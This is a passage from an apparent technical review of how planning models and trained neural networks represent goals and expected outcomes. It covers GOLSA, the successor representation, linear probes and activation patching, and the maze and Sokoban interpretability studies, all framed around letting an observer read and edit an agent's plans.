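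Alternatively, the system can learn about the world first, and an operator can then choose its goal from the things it has learned to represent. GOLSA works this way. It learns its map from random moves, with no reward for reaching any particular place, and the operator then turns on a goal unit. The right goal therefore doesn't have to emerge from a series of examples. The goal is also easier to check because it has its own unit, and the operator can replace it without undoing earlier training.

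Supporters of the idea apply it to much larger systems than GOLSA. In one version, engineers would get a trained network to activate its representation of a concept, confirm this with interpretability tools, and then strengthen the connections from that representation to the part of the system that evaluates outcomes. In another, people would state the goal in words to an agent built around a language model. Learning to predict the world provides far more information than a single reward score, so both versions may have richer representations to select from than rewards alone would create.

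The most serious objection is that people may select the wrong representation. A large network's representation of "human flourishing" might match the human idea in familiar cases but differ in new ones. It could also change if the network kept learning after the selection. Supporters accept both problems, but argue that a representation learned from broad experience is more likely to generalize well than one formed from rewarded examples. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from large networks. GOLSA can't provide that evidence, because a unit that represents one exact situation doesn't generalize to others.

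Another objection is that a system may have no component that treats the selected representation as a goal. Making a language model's activations more like the pattern for a concept can influence what it writes, but it may only make the model mention the concept more often. GOLSA's goal layer directs behavior because the rest of the model was designed to move toward whatever is active there. A trained network may have several partial goals in different places, or tendencies that are not goals at all.

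Finally, people still have to choose the planner's goal. A goal can be clearly represented and still be bad, and even a good goal can leave out constraints on how the planner should reach it, such as the operator's wish to avoid E. Some supporters therefore favor modest goals that leave room for later correction, such as doing what a person means and checking with that person first.

GOLSA therefore supports a limited version of the argument. It shows that a system can learn about its world without a goal, then pursue one it is given later without retraining. In a large system, the difficult steps are finding the right representation and verifying what it means. Neither step was necessary in GOLSA, because its designers decided in advance what every unit stands for.

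### The main limitation and the proposed remedy

Zarr and Brown name the one-hot code as the model's main limitation. It makes large state spaces difficult because the transition layers grow with the square of the number of situations. It also does not suit continuous state spaces, where the agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice. They say they have yet to show that the model can solve non-spatial problems in general, although they report its success with the Tower of Hanoi in the same paper.

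As a remedy, they propose representing each situation as a vector, a list of numbers that can be similar for similar situations, and replacing the learned connections with deep networks. GOLSA could then no longer spread activation through all situations at once, because the situations would not have separate units. Zarr and Brown suggest using Monte Carlo tree search instead, which explores possible sequences of moves one after another and concentrates on the promising ones.

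Such a model would keep some of GOLSA's readability, because it would still have a separate goal and could still produce a plan as a sequence of situations. But it would represent each situation as a vector, and an observer would need a way to tell which situation a vector stood for.

Cheng and Brown addressed the same problem with a different network, which receives the current situation and the goal and proposes a subgoal between them. It can then treat that subgoal as the goal and propose a closer one, repeating this until a simpler network can select an action. To train it, they let an agent wander at random and cut the loops out of its path. If the agent walks A, B, A, E, D, they remove the detour to B and keep A, E, D, which makes E a useful subgoal on the way to D. In a maze of 19 by 19 squares, this method outperformed a standard reinforcement learning system. A later version is called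 *deepGOLSA*, and its abstract describes the approach as scalable.

An observer can still find the next subgoal in this network, as in GOLSA's desired-next-state layer. But here the subgoal is a pattern that the network has generated, and it might lie between the patterns for two real places, so the observer has to compare it with the patterns for known places and decide which is closest.

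## How models represent expected outcomes

When GOLSA plans a walk, an observer can read its predicted location after each step. Its units represent places, so they don't show whether it predicts knocking over a vase on the way. Someone supervising a household robot would want to know about the vase before the robot moved. Whether they could find out depends on how the robot represents outcomes. It might have one unit per outcome, a single value for how good the outcomes are overall, or a vector of learned features.

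### A unit for each response and outcome

In *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, Alexander and Brown (2011) gave each outcome its own unit. Their predicted response-outcome (PRO) model is a theory of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers disagreed about the region's function because it responds to many things, including errors, conflicting cues and changing rewards.

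One of the simulated tasks is the change signal task, in which a person presses a button to match an arrow. On a third of trials a second arrow appears, and the person has to switch to the other button. The response is either "go" or "change", and the result is either correct or an error. The model has a unit for each of the four pairings, such as "go, error".

Each unit learns from its own prediction error:

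δᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) + γVᵢ(t+1) − Vᵢ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the prediction for pairing i, and rᵢ is 1 at the moment that pairing occurs and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, usually 0.95, makes a prediction weaker the further away the outcome is. A positive δᵢ strengthens the connections that produced the prediction, and a negative δᵢ weakens them. A chain of timing units records how long ago the cue appeared, so the model learns both which outcome to expect and when.

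Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same formula with a single V and a single r, the reward. The PRO model applies it to each pairing separately and treats good and bad outcomes alike.

The model also computes two kinds of surprise:

- **Unexpected occurrence:** the sum of max(rᵢ − Vᵢ, 0) over all units
- **Unexpected non-occurrence:** the sum of max(Vᵢ − rᵢ, 0) over all units

Suppose the model predicts "go, correct" at 0.9 and "go, error" at 0.1, and an error follows. The "go, error" unit adds 0.9 to the first sum because the error was unexpected. The "go, correct" unit adds 0.9 to the second sum because the expected success didn't happen. Alexander and Brown call the second sum negative surprise, but it need not be unpleasant, since it also occurs when an expected error doesn't happen.

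A second, faster set of predictions appears as soon as the cue does and can inhibit the units that produce responses. After an error, the model strengthens the inhibition from the pairing that occurred to the response it made. After a correct response, it weakens that inhibition by a tenth as much. The prediction units therefore represent what the model expects, and their outgoing connections store whether to avoid it. An observer can trace a withheld response to a labeled expectation of error.

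### What the model reproduced

Alexander and Brown fitted seven parameters to ten measurements of people's reaction times and error rates. They kept those settings for most of the later simulations and used no brain data in the fitting, so the model could match the direction of effects in the brain but not their exact size.

| Finding | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|
| The region responds to errors, most strongly when errors are rare | The model strongly expected a correct response that didn't occur |
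| It responds more when cues suggest two responses, even if the task requires both | The model predicts two responses at once |
| One component of the EEG signal is larger when people respond slowly | The expected correct response is missing for longer |
| Some monkey neurons grow more active before a reward and stay active if none comes | A unit's prediction of reward continues until the reward cancels it |
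| Activity is higher when the odds of reward keep changing | Old predictions keep failing |
| Correct responses cause more activity than errors when errors are the norm | The model expected an error that didn't occur |

The last finding is a problem for theories in which the region simply detects errors, but it is weaker evidence for separate outcome units. Scans and EEG combine the activity of many neurons, so Alexander and Brown compared these measurements with the total negative surprise over all units, which doesn't show which expected outcome failed to occur. If 70% of responses are errors, the total is 0.7 after a correct response and 0.3 after an error. A model that predicts a single value could produce the same numbers. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error, it would expect 0.3 and be off by 0.7 after a correct response and 0.3 after an error.

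The monkey neurons are better evidence, because different cells seemed to predict reward and error. Alexander and Brown (2014), in *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction*, added a similar case. They used the model's equations to predict cues as well as outcomes, and simulated neurons that respond when a monkey sees a cue for a large reward after a cue for a small one, or the reverse. The experimenters who recorded the neurons had interpreted them as signals of gain and loss. Each unit in the model represents only which cue or reward to expect, not its size, and responds when that event fails to occur. The model reproduced the recorded pattern, so cells that appear to code value may code the identity of an event.

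On one task, when a cue gave no information about the coming trial, the extended model at first responded more to easy trials than to difficult ones, the opposite of what scans had shown. The discrepancy disappeared when Alexander and Brown averaged the model's activity over 1,000 milliseconds instead of 200. They offered the early difference as a prediction that faster recording methods could test.

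The main weakness for an observer is that someone must list the outcomes in advance. Alexander and Brown listed up to eleven events per task. They note that the model's negative surprise is the same whether an expected tone is missing or a new tone replaces it. An observer of that signal would know that something expected hadn't happened, but not what had happened instead. The model also needs events to occur at regular intervals, which they seldom do outside a laboratory.

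### What a single value hides

Suppose a robot can take coffee to the study by a careful route or a quick one. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and breaking a vase is worth −1. On the careful route it has an even chance of delivering the coffee and no chance of breaking the vase. On the quick route it is certain to deliver the coffee but has an even chance of breaking the vase.

| | Careful route | Quick route |
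|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "coffee delivered" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction for "vase broken" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Single value | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| What then happens | No coffee, vase intact | Coffee delivered, vase broken |
| Error in the single value | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Errors in the outcome units | Coffee −0.5, vase 0 | Coffee 0, vase +0.5 |

A robot that stored only the value would represent both routes as 0.5. Its error signal would be the same whether the vase broke or the coffee wasn't delivered. The two outcome units distinguish these cases both before and after the trip.

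From the value, the observer has one equation with two unknowns, coffee − vase = 0.5, and infinitely many pairs of predictions satisfy it. Each further outcome adds another unknown. The value fully determines the predictions only in special cases, such as when exactly one of two outcomes must occur and their worths are known and different. If the designers forgot to assign a broken vase a negative value, the sum would not include it, but a "vase broken" unit could predict the breakage whatever value they gave it.

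The robot also needs the lost information. If the owner stops caring about the vase, the quick route's value should rise to 1 and the careful route's should stay at 0.5. The robot can't work out that change from the stored values, so it has to try the routes again. Zarr and Brown criticize simple reinforcement learning for this kind of relearning.

Psychologists use this difference to find out what animals expect. In the outcome devaluation test described in *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, an animal learns to make different responses for different outcomes. The experimenters then make one outcome unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and watch what the animal does when neither response produces anything. An animal that expects a particular food from each response should make the response for the devalued food less often, while an animal that has stored only a value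 for each response would have no reason to change. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) report in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that animals adjust in some circumstances and not in others, so they probably don't rely on stored values alone.

### Expected visits to named places

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often an agent can expect to be in each situation and leaves the question of worth for later. For a finite set of situations it is a table,

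M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Each entry of T is the probability of moving from one situation to another in one step under the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The identity matrix I counts the present situation as one visit, and γ again discounts later visits.

Suppose the kitchen, hall and study lie in a row, and γ is 0.5. One robot heads for the study and stays there. Another wanders, choosing at random between the kitchen and the study whenever it is in the hall. Each cell below lists the expected discounted visits to the kitchen, hall and study, in that order.

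| Starting place | Robot heading for the study | Wandering robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.17, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Hall | 0, 1, 1 | 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 |
| Study | 0, 0, 2 | 0.17, 0.67, 1.17 |

The first robot is in the kitchen now, which counts as 1. It will be in the hall after one step, which counts as 0.5, and in the study from the second step on, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. A row of the successor representation therefore shows where the robot is likely to go from a given place. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* points out that a column shows which places are likely to lead to a given one.

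If the hall floor has wet paint on it, an observer can tell from the 0.5 in the first row that the robot predicts it will walk through the paint. Because the states are one-hot, each entry corresponds to a named place, and the observer can read it without a decoder. However, an entry doesn't separate when a visit will happen from how likely it is. An entry of 0.25 could mean that the robot is certain to visit in two steps, or that it has an even chance of visiting on the next step.

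To get a value, the robot multiplies each entry by what a visit to that place is worth and adds the results. If only the study matters and each visit there is worth 1, the kitchen has a value of 0.5. If the paint then makes each visit to the hall worth −1, the value drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 without any new learning. A robot that expected to visit neither room would also get a value of 0, so the value alone doesn't show which rooms a robot expects to visit.

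An agent that knows T can calculate M directly (*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, 2026). Otherwise it can learn M with the PRO model's error rule, replacing "this pairing occurred" with "the agent is in this place". Much behavioral and neural evidence suggests that people and animals use a successor representation, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that researchers have largely assumed, rather than tested, how they learn it.

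### Forecasts that depend on the policy

The two robots live in the same house but have different tables, because M depends on the policy the agent follows. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, illustrate this with a maze. For one pair of neighboring squares, the expected number of visits is 5.97 under a random policy and 1.0 under the best policy for reaching the goal. (They start counting at the next step, so their formula has an extra T in front.)

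This causes trouble when the goal changes. Suppose the first robot is in the study and an operator asks it to return to the kitchen. Each place's value is now its number in the kitchen column. The hall and the study both have a value of 0 because the old policy never led from either to the kitchen. The robot therefore has no reason to leave the study. The wandering robot's table has 0.33 for the hall and 0.17 for the study, so that robot sets off in the right direction. The first robot's old values are useless here, although Carvalho and colleagues say that values from an old policy are typically a good first guess.

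GOLSA's designers criticize the successor representation for depending on the agent's policy. Their model stores which moves are possible, whatever the agent usually does, and computes its goal gradient from those moves, which makes it better at pursuing a new goal. But an observer worried about side effects needs to know whether the robot will cross the wet paint, and a map of possible moves shows only that it could. A forecast of what the robot will do has to depend on its policy. That forecast may be out of date, with correct labels but numbers that describe a policy the robot no longer follows.

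Changes in the house cause a similar problem. If someone locks the study, the robot's table still predicts visits there from the kitchen. Russek and colleagues explain that a system that stores individual transitions can adjust as soon as it learns about the locked door, whereas the successor representation has already combined those transitions into long-run totals. They propose either updating the table when the agent has to choose or replaying stored experiences between choices.

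### Features with and without names

The successor representation's table grows with the square of the number of situations, as GOLSA's transition layers do. It also requires a finite, discrete set of situations, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a main limit of the method, along with its dependence on the policy. Successor features avoid the table by predicting features that many situations share. If φ(s) is the list of features present in situation s, the agent predicts the discounted total of each feature along its future path. If φ is one-hot, with a separate feature for each situation, these totals are the successor representation.

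Carvalho and colleagues describe an agent that can open a fridge or a drawer and has features for apples, milk, forks and knives. It predicts apples and milk if it opens the fridge, and forks and knives if it opens the drawer. To make it fetch milk, an operator gives milk a weight of 1 and the other features a weight of 0. The agent multiplies its predictions by these weights and chooses the fridge. This is a factored localist code for outcomes, as easy to read and edit as the PRO model's units. A designer could add a feature for broken glass and see which actions the agent predicts will break glass.

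In most such work people design the features by hand. A network can also learn them, for example by finding features from which it can reconstruct its input, and then nobody has named them. Suppose the robot learns two features with activations of (1, 0) in the kitchen, (0.5, 0.5) in the hall and (0, 1) in the study. When it heads from the kitchen to the study, it predicts

1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.25, 0.75).

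The prediction is accurate, but neither number refers specifically to the hall. An observer would need to know which features go with which room, and even that wouldn't be enough here to tell whether the robot is expected to enter the hall. Another robot's kitchen might have a door straight into the study, with a 60% chance that the robot goes through it at each step. Its expected visits would be 1.25 to the kitchen, 0.75 to the study and none to the hall. Its prediction would also be (1.25, 0.75), even though it would never touch the wet paint.

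Editing fails for the same reason. The operator can put any weights on the two features, but the value of the hall will always be halfway between those of the kitchen and the study, so no setting makes the robot avoid only the hall. Three suitable features would solve this, but the robot may not have learned a third if none of its earlier tasks treated the hall differently.

Some training methods keep part of the labeling. Carvalho and colleagues describe one that learns a separate feature for each training task and makes that feature predict the task's reward. An observer would then know which task's reward each feature predicts, but not which events increase its value. A side effect that didn't matter in any of the tasks would still have no feature of its own.

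### From expected outcomes to a chosen goal

A system can also represent the harmful outcome of an action and take the action anyway. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) suggests that in people this might depend on whether the brain is selecting a goal or already engaged in one, because it evaluates outcomes differently in each state. The paper defines a goal as a distributed representation that links an emotionally meaningful outcome, cues for judging progress and a plan of action.

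In O'Reilly and colleagues' theory, the brain carefully weighs each goal's expected benefits against its drawbacks before selecting one. The anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, estimates the net value of each combination of goal and plan, while the orbitofrontal cortex tracks progress toward the outcome. Once the brain is pursuing a goal, progress matters most. Bursts of dopamine reward each step forward, even if the goal was a poor choice, and a final signal indicates whether the outcome, such as a meal, was better or worse than expected. The brain keeps learning the goal's true drawbacks, but what it learns hardly affects behavior until it next selects a goal. The theory uses this to explain why people may play solitaire for hours yet agonize over which task to start next.

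O'Reilly and colleagues based these principles partly on everyday observations, which they call anecdotal, and first tested their model on a simple foraging task. The division into two states is therefore a hypothesis about the brain, and an artificial system need not share it. If a robot did work this way, reading its activations could mislead an observer, because a unit for "paint on the floor" could stay active throughout the trip but influence only the decision to set out. To check whether the expectation still mattered, the observer could raise that unit's activation halfway to the study and see whether the robot stopped.

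## Reading situations and goals from trained networks that have no unit for them

Suppose the household robot has learned its job by trial and error, and none of its units stands for wet paint. Its overall pattern of activations may still differ between trips that cross the paint and trips that avoid it. Botvinick and Plaut looked for such differences in their coffee network by plotting its activation patterns with multidimensional scaling and measuring their distances to reference patterns. Analysts now more often use linear probes, edits along a probe's direction and interchange interventions.

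### Probes, edits and copied activations

The formula that recovered the key from the robot's rotated code is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, here 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and adds the products. An analyst who doesn't know the formula can record the activations in many situations, label each recording "key" or "no key", and find the weights by training the probe on these examples, without changing the network.

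The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. To take the key away, the analyst moves the pattern along that direction until the probe's output falls from 1 to 0:

(1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

This is exactly the pattern for the same room and door without the key. In general, if p holds the probe's weights and h the activations, the smallest change that brings the output to a chosen value α is

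h′ = h + (α − p·h) p / |p|².

The edit is this clean only if the probe measures only whether the robot has the key. If the robot in the recordings usually had the key when it was in room 4, the probe's trained weights might partly measure the room. The probe would still do well on similar recordings, but an edit along its direction would also push the pattern toward or away from room 4.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, needs no probe. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs the base again with some activations copied from the source. If those activations represent the key and nothing else, the network should behave as it would in the base situation with the source's key.

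### A 20-degree rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which copying single units fails. Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. For the robot, the inputs could be "has key" and "at the door", and the answer could be "unlock". The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

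h₁ = 0.94 × key − 0.34 × door,

h₂ = 0.34 × key + 0.94 × door.

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the robot unlocks the door if this is above 0.

| Key, door | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | No |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | No |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | No |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |

A network without the rotation, in which h₁ represents only the key and h₂ only the door, would give the same four answers. An analyst might therefore guess that h₁ represents the key in the rotated network too. A reading test would support this guess, because h₁ is above 0.5 exactly when the robot has the key.

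Copying h₁ from one run to another shows that the guess is wrong. In the base run, the robot is at the door without the key. In the source run, it is at the door with the key. If h₁ represented having the key, copying it from the source to the base would make the robot unlock the door. Instead the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the robot does nothing. Having the key also adds 0.34 to h₂, which copying h₁ does not transfer. Of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, only this one exposes the error, so an analyst who tried just a few pairs might have accepted the label.

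Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives the right axes. The rotated values y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equal the key and the door exactly. If the analyst copies y₁ from the source and undoes the rotation, the hidden pattern becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the robot unlocks the door.

### Searching for the right axes

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search:

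1. The analyst writes a simple program that solves the task and has named variables, such as "has key".
2. The analyst picks a layer and decides how many rotated dimensions to assign to each variable.
3. For many pairs of base and source, a computer rotates both hidden patterns, copies one variable's dimensions from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
4. The computer makes the same swap in the program, which gives the answer the network should have produced. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the two answers closer, while the network's weights stay fixed.

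Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, writes the swap in one line:

h(new) = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q h(base) + D Q h(source)].

Q is the rotation, and D selects the dimensions to copy. The remaining dimensions hold activity that doesn't affect behavior. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the right answer.

Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on networks that compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their program had a variable for whether each pair matched. A search over groups of whole units found an alignment with only 60% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Turning the learned rotation into the closest alignment with whole units gave 73%. Distributed alignment search itself reached 100% in a layer of 16 units. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to find the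 rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. The method didn't confirm a program whose only variable was the identity of the first object, where its accuracy stayed near 50%.

A variable can get a high alignment score even when the network stores only the information needed to compute it. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for the variable "this word entails that word". They could then split the aligned representation almost completely into the identities of the two words, so the model was apparently storing both words rather than the relation between them.

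### A maze network with a goal that analysts could move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, were among the first to locate a goal inside a trained agent. Their network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of a maze as input. In training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A classifier that used three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy which of the two it would go to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

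About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 units. All the units in a channel apply the same weights to different parts of the image, so each channel works like a map. The researchers looked through these maps and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was.

They tested the 11 channels with interchange interventions, measuring the most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed that move in 40% of 200 mazes. Copying them from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about other things.

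Mini and colleagues then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Raising an activation in all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

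They also calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. An analyst who had only tried adding the difference might have concluded that it had nothing to do with the goal.

### A plan on the Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or a model of the game. The network has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

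For each square of the 8 × 8 board, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off that square, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations at that square, and it had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

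Together, the answers for all the squares form arrows that usually link boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, which suggests that the network was still improving its plan during those steps.

To change the plan, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could take either. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route begins. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, and the box did in 56 to 81%. With random directions of similar size, the player took the long route in about 30% of cases and the box in 4 to 32%.

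In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a network with 1.29 million parameters. They used standard hard levels instead of specially built ones and usually changed only one square at a time. In the table below, F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a probe misses cases or reports false ones. For the average, an edit succeeds if the network makes the intended move; for the best case, only one of the possible alternatives has to work.

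| Probe for | F1 | Edits that succeed on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A year later, some of the same researchers found that they could read this network's plan without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and labeled 75 of them. In a "box goes right" channel, for example, a unit is highly active if the network will push a box right from that unit's square. This comes close to a factored localist code for moves, although several channels share each direction. The network's design helped because every channel already had one unit per square, so the researchers only had to discover the direction.

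Fifty-nine channels are labeled as holding the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Edits to the channels for boxes succeeded in 86.3% of cases, about the same as the box probe's best case. For the player's direction, edits to the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Easier levels may explain part of that gap, but the researchers also found that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

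Using the labels, the researchers also traced how the network builds a plan. Some weights extend a path by one square in a channel's direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions are active at the same square, they inhibit each other until one dominates. GOLSA spreads activation backward from its goal in a similar way, but its designers built that in, whereas this network learned it from rewards. To test their account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. This change enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

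### Information the network may not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network simple enough that mistakes in interpreting it are easy to see. The network turns a number x into three hidden activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ has no effect on the output.

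The results in the Sokoban table could be a milder case of the same thing. The probe for the next box is right fairly often, yet edits along its direction rarely change what the network does. The network may predict which box comes next without using that prediction, or the edits may have been too weak. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan at one square, while the activations at other squares still represented the old plan. Bush and colleagues changed several squares and renewed the edit at every step, and they redirected the player in nearly all cases. The two studies also used different levels. In ordinary play, the player's own path matters mainly when the player isn't pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues say that this lowered the scores for the player's direction. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

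Probes for the future can also succeed when an agent has no plan. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained an agent with 512 recurrent units to find food and water and avoid predators in a large world, of which it sees only a small part. They tested how well a linear decoder could recover the agent's past and future positions from the 512 activations. Success would be consistent with planning, but an agent walking in a straight line would also have a predictable future position. The methods they list for studying such agents are decoding, regression and the removal of whole components, none of which involves changing a represented position to see where the agent goes. Their best evidence that the agent uses its position is that agents not trained to report their own position did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

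### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit that succeeds can mislead as well. In the three-unit network, h₃ carries x to the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose an analyst runs the network on 2 and on 6, which gives hidden patterns of (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). The analyst then takes the second run's value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ and copies it into the first run. The two patterns differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the copying spreads the difference equally over both units and produces (4, 2, 2). The output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the network had received a 6, even though h₃, the only unit that normally carries the number to the output, still holds 2.

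Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and it relies partly on which name came first. Distributed alignment search found a direction for this order in one of the model's layers of hidden units. Copying activations along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the edit's effect fell to 13.5%.

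They also found a direction that passed these checks. It lay in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Copying along it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The figure was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that later layers can't read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The three-unit network lends the objection some support, because mathematically the mixed direction carries x as well as h₃ does. Along that direction, the hidden pattern has a size of x/√2 and an output weight of √2, so the direction alone accounts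 for the whole output, and all other contributions cancel out.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded this about their small example in the original paper, but argued that in a language model, the same change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, such as a hidden layer and the residual stream. This argument is a good reason to doubt that the hidden layer normally carries the order of the names. It doesn't settle which directions are real inside a single layer, where an analyst can choose the axes. Comparing an edit with a swap of the whole component is useful on either view, because it can show that the edit created an effect the component doesn't usually have.

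### Variables nobody thought to look for

An analyst must decide what to label in the recordings before training a probe, and must propose a program before running distributed alignment search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that researchers have proposed by hand only a few of the vast number of possible programs. It adds that the usual accuracy score assumes that different variables use separate activations, which may not be true if a network stores more features than it has units, known as superposition.

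Researchers can sometimes tell that their account of a network is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Moving the cheese in the maze had more effect than any edit to the network, and 21 channels in the Sokoban network still have no label.

An analyst can plot everything a small enough network represents. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals. In one task, two monkeys chose between an option that was rewarded 70% of the time and one that was rewarded 30% of the time, and the odds switched without warning partway through each block of trials. It was not known how the monkeys learned this simple task.

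All that a one-unit network retains from earlier trials is one number, which fixes its current preference:

L = log(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2).

Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after each trial against L itself, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward. The preference stops changing where a curve crosses zero. In the network for one monkey, unrewarded choices pulled the preference toward indifference, as they do in simple reinforcement learning. An ideal statistician would instead have counted a missing reward as evidence for the other option. The curves also bent, so the effect of a reward depended on how strong the preference already was. None of the more than 30 standard models in the comparison had this property.

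For the network with two units, the researchers drew arrows on a plane to show how each kind of trial changes the network's state. Each unit fed only one of the two actions, which prevented the kind of rotation that hid the key in the earlier example. The arrows showed that the value of an unrewarded option drifted toward the value of the other option rather than toward zero. With this drift added, a standard model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did.

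These networks predicted the animals' choices better than all the standard models, but they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal. Training a larger network on all the animals first, and then using it to teach the small ones, reduced this to 350 in one task. A good fit shows that one or two numbers are enough to predict an animal's choices, but it doesn't show that the brain stores them in one or two neurons. People's choices in more complex tasks required 5 to 20 units. A two-dimensional plot can show only two units, so Ji-An and colleagues summarized networks of three and four units with regressions, and an analyst again has to choose the variables for these.

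### The same risks with labeled units

A labeled unit can be read without a probe, but the network may not use it. After long practice, the Goal Circuit network made its drinks almost as reliably with its goal units off as with them on. To find out whether a labeled unit matters, an observer still has to change it and see what happens, just as with a representation found by a probe.

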